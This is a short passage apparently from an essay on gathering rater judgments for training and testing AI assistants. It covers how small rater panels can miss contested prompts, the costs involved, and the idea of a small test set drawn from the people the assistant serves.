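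This plan will miss some contested prompts. If opinion is split 45 to 55, five random raters will all agree about 7% of the time, and the developer will have no reason to look further. The figures also leave out the cost of writing guidelines, training raters and surveying the public. Coyne adds that separate pipelines need more computing power, and that at some point dividing them further will not be worth the expense.

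A developer who cannot afford new training labels can still collect a small test set by asking raters what the assistant should do. Balagopalan and colleagues describe this as the simplest remedy for people who use existing models. A few hundred such judgments about requests like the false excuse, collected from the people the assistant will serve, would show how often a model trained on preferences gives replies they think it should not give.
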